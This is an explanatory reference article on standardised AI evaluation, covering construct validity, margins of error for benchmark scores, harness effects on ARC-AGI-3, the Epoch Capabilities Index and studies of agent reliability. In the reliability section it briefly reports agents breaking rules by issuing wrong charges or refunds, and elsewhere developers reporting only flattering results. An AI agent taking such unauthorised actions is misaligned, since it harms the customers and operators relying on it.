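# Standardised Evaluation of AI Systems: Measuring Performance, Transparency and Social Effects

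## What it means to evaluate an AI system

Evaluating an AI system means gathering evidence about what it can do, how it behaves and how it affects people, and interpreting it for a purpose, such as choosing a product or deciding whether to release one. Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Researchers also ask experts and users to judge outputs, run trials in which only some people get the AI system, study records of use, and audit what developers publish. All of this is called "evaluation", which causes some confusion. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a review that drew 730 recommended practices from 52 studies, found the word used for anything from a narrow measurement protocol to an assessment of systemic risk. The meaning a study started from strongly shaped its recommendations.

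Some evaluation results have legal consequences. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues point out in *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models classified as posing systemic risk have considerably more obligations, and a benchmark that measures the wrong thing can put a model in the wrong class.

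### From a claim to a score

In the claim "this model reasons well about mathematics", mathematical reasoning is the construct, which is the property an evaluation is meant to measure. Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so an evaluator has to define it first and then infer it from something observable.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe four levels that social scientists use to measure contested ideas such as democracy or ideology. The first is the background concept, which for mathematical reasoning is everything people might mean by the term. The evaluator narrows this to an explicit definition that specifies what will count as evidence, such as correct final answers, correct intermediate steps, or perhaps the absence of redundant steps. The definition guides the design of the instruments (the problems and scoring rules), which produce the measurements.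 Wallach and colleagues criticise machine learning researchers for tending to go straight from the background concept to the instruments. Two well-known benchmarks show why the definition matters. MATH was based on an idea of mathematics as problem-solving ability, and FrontierMath on AI's potential contribution to mathematical research, so two models could rank in opposite orders on them even if no one had made a mistake.

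Suppose the evaluator chooses to measure correct answers to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils. The task is a set of these problems, and the metric, the rule that turns observations into a number, is the share the model gets right. In an example from Salaudeen and colleagues, the model solves 15 of 20 problems, a score of 75 percent. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (2024) offers a template for stating such a measurement in full: measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. One of its examples is the average performance of a tutoring system on test questions from the mathematics section of South Korea's university entrance exam. The population is the part people most often omit, and without it nobody can tell what the 20 problems are a sample of.

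The score is also uncertain. If the 20 problems were a random draw from all olympiad problems, a 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 53 to 89 percent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance. That is easy to do here, because 75 percent is the exact score on these 20 problems but only a rough estimate for olympiad problems in general. The score also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and settings an evaluator adjusts to bring out what a model can do.

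The last step is to interpret the score. Salaudeen and colleagues consider two conclusions from the 75 percent: that the model can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. They accept the first as reasonable and reject the second as a much larger inference. Even the first should be checked, since olympiad problems draw on school topics like geometry and number theory and seldom require linear algebra. More generally, they argue that validity depends on the claim as well as the test, so a benchmark that cannot support a sweeping claim may still support a modest one. Some measurement theorists disagree and treat validity as a property of the test itself. The claim-centred view is more useful to readers who rely on scores published by others, because they can adjust only the claim.

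### The model and the system

An AI model is the trained program that produces outputs. An AI system is the model together with the tools, instructions, interface and people around it in use. The same model might be used in a tutoring site, with a calculator and instructions to be patient, and in a bank's internal help desk, with access to account rules. Testing the model alone does not evaluate either system.

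Most testing has focused on the model. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of generative AI evaluations up to December 2023, in which fewer than 6 percent took account of interaction between people and the system and fewer than 10 percent considered the wider context. Researchers have since done more work on both. For example, the ARIA pilot (NIST, 2025) used model testing, field testing and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The organisers then combined expert annotations of the results with the testers' own perceptions.

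### Validity, reliability and baselines

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Wallach and colleagues cite earlier research in which scores on mathematical tasks correlated with how often particular numbers appeared in the training data. Reasoning should not depend on familiarity with a number, so a score that does is partly measuring something else.

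External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the test setting. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a benchmark on which AI-written code runs correctly, while records from actual use show people misunderstanding the code and applying it wrongly. They suggest adding a test of whether people can read the code, because the benchmark accurately measured only whether it worked.

The reliability of a measurement is the degree to which repeating it gives the same result. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) asked Google's LaMDA model about the importance of family in May 2022, changing only whether the question said "important", "not important" or "unimportant", and got different answers. Any one wording would have seemed to give a clear finding about the model's values, but a different wording would have contradicted it. System reliability, by contrast, is how consistently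 the system itself behaves. A tutoring system that answers the same question differently every day has poor system reliability, and a good test would consistently detect this.

A baseline is the result that people, or an existing method, achieve on the same task. On GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, experts with PhDs answer about 65 percent correctly. Without that figure, a score of 70 percent might look mediocre. In a policy brief from Stanford University, *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues judge that a high GPQA score largely supports the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in those three fields. They want more evidence before extending the claim to other sciences and find the extension to general reasoning mostly unsupported, though they call these ratings subjective. Comparison with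 the expert baseline does not support a claim about general reasoning either, because beating experts at a narrow task is still evidence about that task. The baseline also does not measure uplift, the change in what people achieve when they have an AI system compared with when they do not.

### Performance, transparency and social effects

Performance is how well a model or system does a task, and the olympiad score is a measure of it. Transparency covers disclosure and explanation. Disclosure is what developers publish about training data, energy use, testing and so on. Explanation is whether anyone can give an accurate account of why a system produced a particular output. The two need separate tests because a company could publish every document it has about a model whose behaviour nobody can explain.

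Social effects are the hardest to define. For *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society*, Solaiman, Talat and colleagues (2023) held workshops with thirty experts from industry, universities, civil society and government to categorise these effects, then spent a year reviewing the literature. The resulting framework has two levels.

The lower level holds what evaluators can measure on a base system, one that has no particular application yet. It has seven categories:

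- bias, stereotypes and representational harms
- cultural values and sensitive content
- disparate performance between groups
- privacy and data protection
- financial costs
- environmental costs
- the labour of the people who label data and moderate content

The upper level covers five kinds of effects that arise only when the system interacts with the people and institutions around it: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and the wider ecosystem and environment.

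Language shows the difference between testing a model and studying its social effects. Before release, an evaluator can give a model the same questions in English and in Yoruba and compare its accuracy. Solaiman and colleagues are concerned that, after release, a model that works best in English could give people elsewhere a reason to use English and shut out those who don't know it. Tests of the model alone cannot detect this, so evaluators have to observe people over time in a place where the system is in use. Solaiman and colleagues connect every category at the lower level to at least one at the upper level, but they base these connections on expert judgement and the literature. Researchers still need to measure how much a given gap in accuracy changes language use.

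The scheme by Solaiman and colleagues covers only harmful impacts, so a complete account of social effects must also include benefits. Several of its lower-level categories also depend on disclosure. The researchers describe information on emissions as scarce and the work of data labellers as often poorly documented or undocumented, so weak transparency can leave a social effect unmeasured even where a method for measuring it exists.

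### What a standard can fix

*Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which many comparisons are between unlike things. Standards can do much to correct this by settling definitions, so that two teams reporting "stereotyping" mean the same thing. They can also fix procedures and data. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a NIST programme that began in July 2026 supplies common data, metrics and scoring. It hides the test sets from developers to prevent contamination, the presence of test questions or close variants in a model's training data. Standards can also settle what evaluators report. Choong and colleagues propose that every evaluation scenario state its sector, users, intended outcomes, expected impacts and metrics, among other elements. They tested the idea in finance,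 expanding six uses of AI into 107 detailed scenarios with the help of a language model and human reviewers. Practice lags behind such proposals. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, an announcement of draft guidance for 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

A single evaluation procedure for every purpose is probably unattainable. A bank buying a system to draft credit memos needs to know about errors in those memos, but a regulator worried about biological weapons does not. Wallach and colleagues add that an instrument validated in one context may fail in another, so evaluators have to revalidate it for each new context. The categories used to evaluate bias vary by place and change over time, and Solaiman and colleagues conclude that bias evaluation "cannot be fully standardized and static". A stereotype detector can flag a factual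 statement that a certain population has a high rate of lactose intolerance. Choosing what to test is also a value judgement, since testing for one harm uses resources that could go to testing for another.

One option is to standardise how people design evaluations but not what the evaluations contain. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework, on which it sought comments in August 2026, takes this approach. UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, describes it as a four-stage method for building customised assessments. The drawback is that two organisations can follow the same four stages and still produce results that nobody can compare. Choong and colleagues consider it an open research question how similar two scenarios must be before a comparison is valid.

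### The case for an evaluation science

Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluation to become a science, with testable hypotheses and instruments that improve over time. They observe that researchers now build benchmarks quickly and expect them to be obsolete within months. They base their argument on three lessons from older industries.

They argue that evaluation made products safer when it tracked real-world risks. Drug makers test in stages before approval, and reporting systems then catch problems the trials missed. Reports to a US vaccine database helped reveal myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination, and led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17.

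Metrics also need revision. Work on car safety first focused on driver error, then on how well cars protected their occupants, and in Europe later also on the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Early thermometers gave different readings, and physicists learned what temperature is by trying to make them agree. Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example for AI. Evaluators can check a model's outputs for factual accuracy, but they need studies with people to find out whether people believe a falsehood, and studies of platforms to find out how it spreads.

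Evaluating AI systems can require substantial money and computing power. In 2022, running HELM, Stanford's benchmark suite, once on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for the commercial models, even though two companies waived their charges. The open models required 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. By contrast, researchers could run older language benchmarks on a laptop in a few hours.

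The analogy with medicine has weaknesses, some of which Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge. Developers design generative AI for open-ended use, so it has no equivalent of the disease a drug is meant to treat. The same input can produce different outputs, and relationships between users and chatbots may change over months. There is also little direct evidence yet that the programme works for AI, and Weidinger and colleagues can cite only early efforts to build tests from real interactions. Still, the alternative is to keep relying on pre-release scores whose connection to later use nobody has checked, and the history of medicine gives no reason to expect good results from that approach.

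CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has turned much of this into a research agenda. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists the open questions under ten topics and calls the selection initial.

| Topic | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Construct validity | How to choose targets and metrics that fit the concept, for example "productivity"; how to tell best-case or worst-case performance from the average |
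| Generalisation | How far results carry over to other tasks; how well tests before release predict function, risks and impacts afterwards |
| Benchmark design | How to build, grade and vet benchmarks; how much prompts sway results; how to detect overlap with training data |
| New instruments | When a model's reasoning or internal activations give better evidence than outputs alone; when AI systems may grade other AI systems |
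| Uncertainty | How to identify, quantify and communicate its sources |
| Baselines | Which comparisons to use with non-AI methods and with people who have AI help |
| Comparison | How to compare or combine results from different evaluations |
| Reporting | What evaluators and benchmark developers should disclose |
| Outcomes in use | How to measure, reproducibly, the changes that AI and its safeguards cause |
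| Consultation | How to involve users, subject experts and the public |

The centre has since worked on several of these. According to NIST's list, its publications include the report on statistical models, another on monitoring systems after release, and draft practices for evaluating uplift, which are open for comment until 22 February 2027.

### Five criteria of maturity

Some metrics are much more developed than others, and common criteria make them easier to compare. The five criteria below are this reference's own. No standards body has adopted them, but each addresses a complaint made by the researchers discussed above.

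1. An agreed definition: evaluators share a written account of what the metric counts and which construct it stands for.
2. A repeatable procedure: another team could carry out the same measurement from the published description.
3. A stated uncertainty: the result comes with a margin of error, and the evaluator says what the margin covers.
4. Comparability between evaluators: different teams measuring the same system get results close enough to set side by side.
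5. A shown link to outcomes that matter: someone has checked that the metric goes with something people care about outside the test.

The olympiad score is fairly repeatable if the evaluator publishes the problems and settings. "Accuracy on olympiad problems" has a clear definition, but the definition of "mathematical reasoning" is contested. A margin of error is easy to add. Comparability depends on whether both teams allowed the same tools and number of attempts. The 75 percent score does not measure outcomes, so a school choosing a tutoring system would need a study of pupils. This fifth criterion, evidence about outcomes, is the most expensive to meet, but a metric can satisfy the other four and still measure something useless.

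## Benchmark tests: how a score and its margin of error are calculated

A benchmark score, like the 75 percent on olympiad problems in the previous section, is usually an average of marks. Two teams can run the same benchmark on the same model and publish scores tens of points apart, partly because they set up the test differently and partly by chance. The usual margin of error accounts only for the part due to chance.

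### From prompt to score

A benchmark run needs a harness, the program that puts the questions to the model and collects the replies. For each question the harness fills in a template, which may contain instructions and a few solved examples, and sends it to the model as a prompt. It also fixes settings such as the maximum length of the reply and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. The harness then extracts the answer from the reply. A scoring rule compares the answer with a key, runs it if it is code, or passes it to another model for grading. On most benchmarks a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If s₁ is the mark on the first question and there are n questions, then

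accuracy = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Choices about how to elicit answers affect the score at every step. If the harness looks for a letter on the last line and the model ends with a polite sentence, a correct answer scores zero. A model may solve problems with a code interpreter that it cannot solve without one. The score also depends on the number of attempts. A model with a 40 percent chance on every question will get about 92 percent of them right at least once in five independent tries, because 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92. Evaluators call this measure pass@5, which is very different from accuracy on a single try, here 40 percent.

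For agents, which are AI systems that take many actions in a row, the harness also determines what the model remembers between actions. This had a large effect on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules agents have to discover by playing. Scores depend on how few actions an agent needs compared with people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8 percent. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises a long conversation instead of cutting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

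OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, later found a similar effect. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for a newer model with two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the "provider adapter" keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
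|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, the model scored 34 points higher than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness. Many news reports then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although they came from different harnesses. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this comparison.

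ARC Prize now publishes both results. It defends the standard harness as a way to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface, and treats the adapter as a test of what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it. Someone choosing a product should probably give more weight to the adapter result, since it is closer to what customers use. The best scores in the two harnesses are 37 points apart, and a margin of error calculated from the questions does not account for that difference.

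### The margin of error of one score

Most people who read a benchmark score care about the skill behind it more than about those particular questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, therefore treats the questions as a random draw from an imaginary, infinite pool of similar ones. Another draw would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error (SE) estimates how much scores typically vary from draw to draw:

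SE = √(variance of the marks / n)

If every mark is 0 or 1 and the accuracy is p, this becomes

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 82 percent of 200 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or 2.7 percentage points. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 77 to 87 percent. Halving the interval's width takes four times as many questions.

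The formula fails when questions come in groups. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, but they are translations of only 250 problems. A model that fails a problem in Spanish will probably fail it in French too, so the 2,500 marks carry less information than they seem to. The remedy, which social scientists developed, is the clustered standard error:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

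Here s̄ is the average mark, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If marks within groups tend to rise and fall together, the sum is positive and the error grows. Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, and from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

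Chance also enters through the model, which may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Suppose the harness asks each question K times and averages the marks. Then

variance of the score = (V_between + V_within / K) / n

where V_between measures how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and V_within how much its marks vary when it repeats a question. Repetition reduces only the V_within part. In Miller's example, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. No amount of repetition can cut it by more than two thirds, and after that only new questions help.

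Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero as a way to remove V_within with less computation. At that setting, the model nearly always gives its most likely answer. In the same example with true-or-false questions, its chance of answering a question correctly becomes 1 if it was above one half and 0 if it was below. V_between therefore triples from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of asking once at the normal temperature. The evaluator gains no precision and tests the model in a setting that people may not use.

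Many evaluators still skip these steps. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for such calculations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 percent too small. If the reported standard error is half its correct size, an interval labelled 95 percent contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time.

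### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose model A scores 82 percent and model B 78 percent on the same 200 questions. Their standard errors are about 2.7 and 2.9 points. If the models had answered separate sets of 200 questions, these errors would combine as √(2.7² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.0 points, and the 95 percent interval for the four-point gap would run from about −3.8 to +11.8. Because that interval includes zero, the gap would not be enough to show that A is better.

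But the models answered the same questions, so an evaluator can compare them one question at a time.

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 144 | 20 | 164 |
| A wrong | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

On 168 questions both models were right or both were wrong, so the difference in marks is zero. It is +1 on the 20 questions that only A got right and −1 on the 12 that only B got right. The average difference is 8/200, or 0.04, and the variance of the differences is 32/200 − 0.04² = 0.1584. The standard error of the gap is √(0.1584/200), about 2.8 points. This method, called paired comparison, gives a smaller error because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference.

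The interval now runs from −1.5 to +9.5. It still includes zero, so 200 questions are not enough to establish that A is better. If the gap and the pattern of disagreement stayed the same, the interval would exclude zero once 1.96 × √(0.1584/n) fell below 0.04, which takes about 380 questions. Without pairing, excluding zero would take about 770.

Even 380 is too few for planning a test. If the true gap is four points, a test of that size will show a gap above four points about half the time and below it the other half, so it would miss a real difference in roughly every second attempt. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a gap with a chosen probability. For an 80 percent chance it is

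n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / gap²

which comes to about 780 questions here. Under slightly different assumptions, Miller needs 969 questions to detect a three-point gap and recommends that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000. With 198 questions, the size of the widely used GPQA-Diamond set, the smallest gap that a test would detect four times in five is 13.2 points, or 7.5 points if the evaluator collects ten answers per question. A ranking that separates leading models by one or two points on a few hundred questions has very little behind it.

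### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

A benchmark score can estimate two quantities, which *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3) calls benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is performance on the imaginary pool of all similar questions. A company that wants to know whether a chatbot handles its own fixed list of 200 customer questions needs only benchmark accuracy. The estimate can be the same number for both, but the margins of error differ. The margin for benchmark accuracy reflects only how the model's answers vary between runs, while the margin for generalised accuracy also reflects the choice of questions.

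The team tested 22 leading language models on the benchmarks GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a multilingual knowledge test). They compared three ways of calculating the intervals. The simple average divides the standard deviation of the results by √n. The method they call regression-free also uses averages but takes account of repeated trials on each question. The third uses a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical technique established in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. NIST illustrates the widths of the intervals with results from GPQA-Diamond.

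| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Much too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| GLMM | Not compared | Narrowest, if its assumptions hold |

The team's methods all gave similar accuracy estimates. Conclusions about which model is better depended more on whether the team was estimating benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy, because some pairs of models may differ significantly in the first but not the second. An evaluator could then show that model A outperforms model B on GPQA-Diamond, but not that A is better at graduate-level science questions in general.

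A GLMM estimates the abilities of the models and the difficulties of the questions together. In its simplest form, the probability p that a model answers a question correctly follows from

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50 percent. One more unit of ability raises it to 73 percent, and two more units raise it to 88 percent. The analyst treats the difficulties as "random effects", meaning draws from a common distribution, usually a bell curve. This lets the analyst draw conclusions about questions nobody has asked yet. Analysts can also add terms for other sources of variation. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), for example, compares language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, with one term for the model, one for the question and a random effect for the paper. This method requires more assumptions,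 such as a bell curve for the difficulties, which may not hold. Evaluators can check some of them against the data.

On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were estimated to be harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions. Question writers had labelled the questions at three levels, from hard undergraduate to expert, but the median difficulty for the models was about the same at each level, and difficulty varied most among the hard undergraduate questions. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. In either case, the labels do not support a claim that a model can answer undergraduate science questions but not expert ones.

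A GLMM can also separate the two kinds of variance in Miller's formula, between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. The models averaged roughly 83 percent on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Results varied more between questions on the table task, and more between repeated answers on the logic task. To measure performance more precisely, an evaluator would gain relatively more from adding new questions to the table task and from repeating questions on the logic task.

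### Merging many benchmarks into one scale

No single benchmark can track progress for long, because the best models eventually score close to 100 percent. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), according to its *Overview*. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the approach. Google DeepMind funded the research, and some of its staff co-wrote the paper.

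The method resembles the GLMM, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions. It comes from item response theory, which testing bodies use to compare pupils who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula as

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but going from an expected 20 percent to 80 percent takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its own level, and WeirdML is informative over a wider range.

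Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together. If one model was tested on benchmarks 1 and 2 and another on benchmarks 2 and 3, their results on benchmark 2 connect all three. Epoch first rescales multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. It then fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so these two have no interval. It reports a 90 percent interval for each of the other models, which describes the model's position relative to these two. Epoch AI's figures for models released up to August 2026 include the following.

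| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" (Epoch AI, November 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 169. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Fable 5.2. A small lead is weak evidence that one model is better. For example, Fable 5 was less than one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, and both intervals are about six points wide. A strict comparison would need an interval for the difference between the two scores because, as in the paired comparison,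 the estimates share some of their errors.

Merging benchmark scores into a single number makes sense only if the benchmarks largely reflect one general ability. There is decent evidence that they do. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 overall and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories. Some of this correlation would appear anyway, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. The single number also hides differences between the top models that matter to users. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but behind it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering version.

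The index also relies on scores from Epoch's own tests, public leaderboards and developers' reports, and whoever ran each set of tests chose the harness. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may report only flattering results, and uses its own tests and independent leaderboards to counter this. It also warns that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do so more aggressively. Because Epoch fits all the data jointly, new data can change a model's index value even if nobody has retested the model, so values from different months may not be comparable. Astra's score was 166 in Lee's analysis and 169 in the November brief.

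A high place on the index does not guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### System reliability: does an agent succeed every time?

An average score also doesn't show how consistently an agent performs on each task, which matters when it acts without supervision. For example, two agents could each succeed 70 percent of the time. Agent X has a 70 percent chance of success on every task, while Agent Y always succeeds on 70 percent of the tasks and always fails on the rest.

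| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| At least one success in five tries | 99.8% | 70% |
| Five successes in five tries | 17% | 70% |

A company could find out which tasks Agent Y fails and give those to its staff, but it cannot do this with Agent X, which may fail any task on any day. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from Princeton University researchers, uses this contrast to argue that NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks should treat repeated runs as a basic requirement.

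The comment draws on a larger study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), in which Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues borrowed ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. They defined twelve metrics in four groups and applied them to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve web browsing and handling files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates an airline help desk.

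| Group | How the team measured it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Five runs of each task, comparing results, the mix and order of actions, and costs | Low consistency of results in all models; similar actions from run to run, but in varying order |
| Robustness | Tool faults with a probability of 20 percent, changed data formats, and five rewordings of each instruction | Little harm from faults and format changes in most models; large differences between models after rewording |
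| Predictability | The agent's confidence in its own work, compared with the result | Better-calibrated confidence in newer models; no clear gain on GAIA in telling successes from failures |
| Safety | A language model checked transcripts for broken rules and rated the harm | Fewer violations by the newest models; wrong charges or refunds were the most common |

The two findings on predictability are compatible. An agent that always states 70 percent confidence and succeeds 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence doesn't help predict which tasks it will fail.

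To measure consistency, the team calculates (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averages the results across tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If p were the true success rate instead of the share from five runs, Agent X would score 0.16 and Agent Y would score 1. Using only five runs makes agents look somewhat more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeded at random half the time would average about 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly.

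Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. They keep safety separate so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose substantially. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. The formula may also contribute, since it counts a weak model as consistent when it fails the same task every time. Consistency therefore needs to be read alongside accuracy.

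The evidence comes from only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and the 26 airline tasks are a very small sample. The original set had 50, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of them. These errors had distorted the calibration results in particular, because an agent that was right and confident looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong. The team also set the temperature to zero where the models allowed it, which may make agents look more reliable than they are in normal use. The study does not include GPT-6 Astra or the Claude Fable models, so the size of the problem in the newest agents is uncertain.

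How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether someone checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent which fails unpredictably on 10 percent of tasks may be useful as an assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable if it issues refunds on its own.

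## Whether benchmarks measure what they claim

A benchmark score can have a narrow margin of error and still be poor evidence of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. To find out how often this happens, researchers have reviewed how people build benchmarks, compared results across many benchmarks and checked individual questions by hand.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model then cut them to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the construct, the tasks, the metric and the claims.

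| Practice | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives a definition that is widely agreed | About 41% |
| Offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Draws at least some questions at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

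The contested definitions were often for constructs like "harmlessness", which people understand in many ways. Sampling was another common weakness, as about 39 percent of the benchmarks took at least some questions from data that was easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics contest that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles more awkward numbers.

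Second reviewers coded 46 of the papers in the review, and agreement between reviewers averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the review's percentages are less precise than they look. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the construct, state what it excludes and measure its parts separately.
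2. Measure only that construct, for example by checking whether models fail because of the answer format.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of tasks.
4. If the questions come from an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on both.
5. Prepare for contamination, and keep some questions back.
6. Report sample sizes and uncertainty.
7. Analyse the errors models make, and whether something other than the construct explains them.
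8. Justify the choice of tasks and metrics as a measure of the construct.

Bean and colleagues try it out on GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Its creators defined the construct, wrote new questions and reported variation between runs. But a model that reasons correctly can still lose marks for bad arithmetic, so Bean and colleagues would let it answer with an expression that the scoring program evaluates. They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid for school mathematics and that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support.

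### Convergent and discriminant validity

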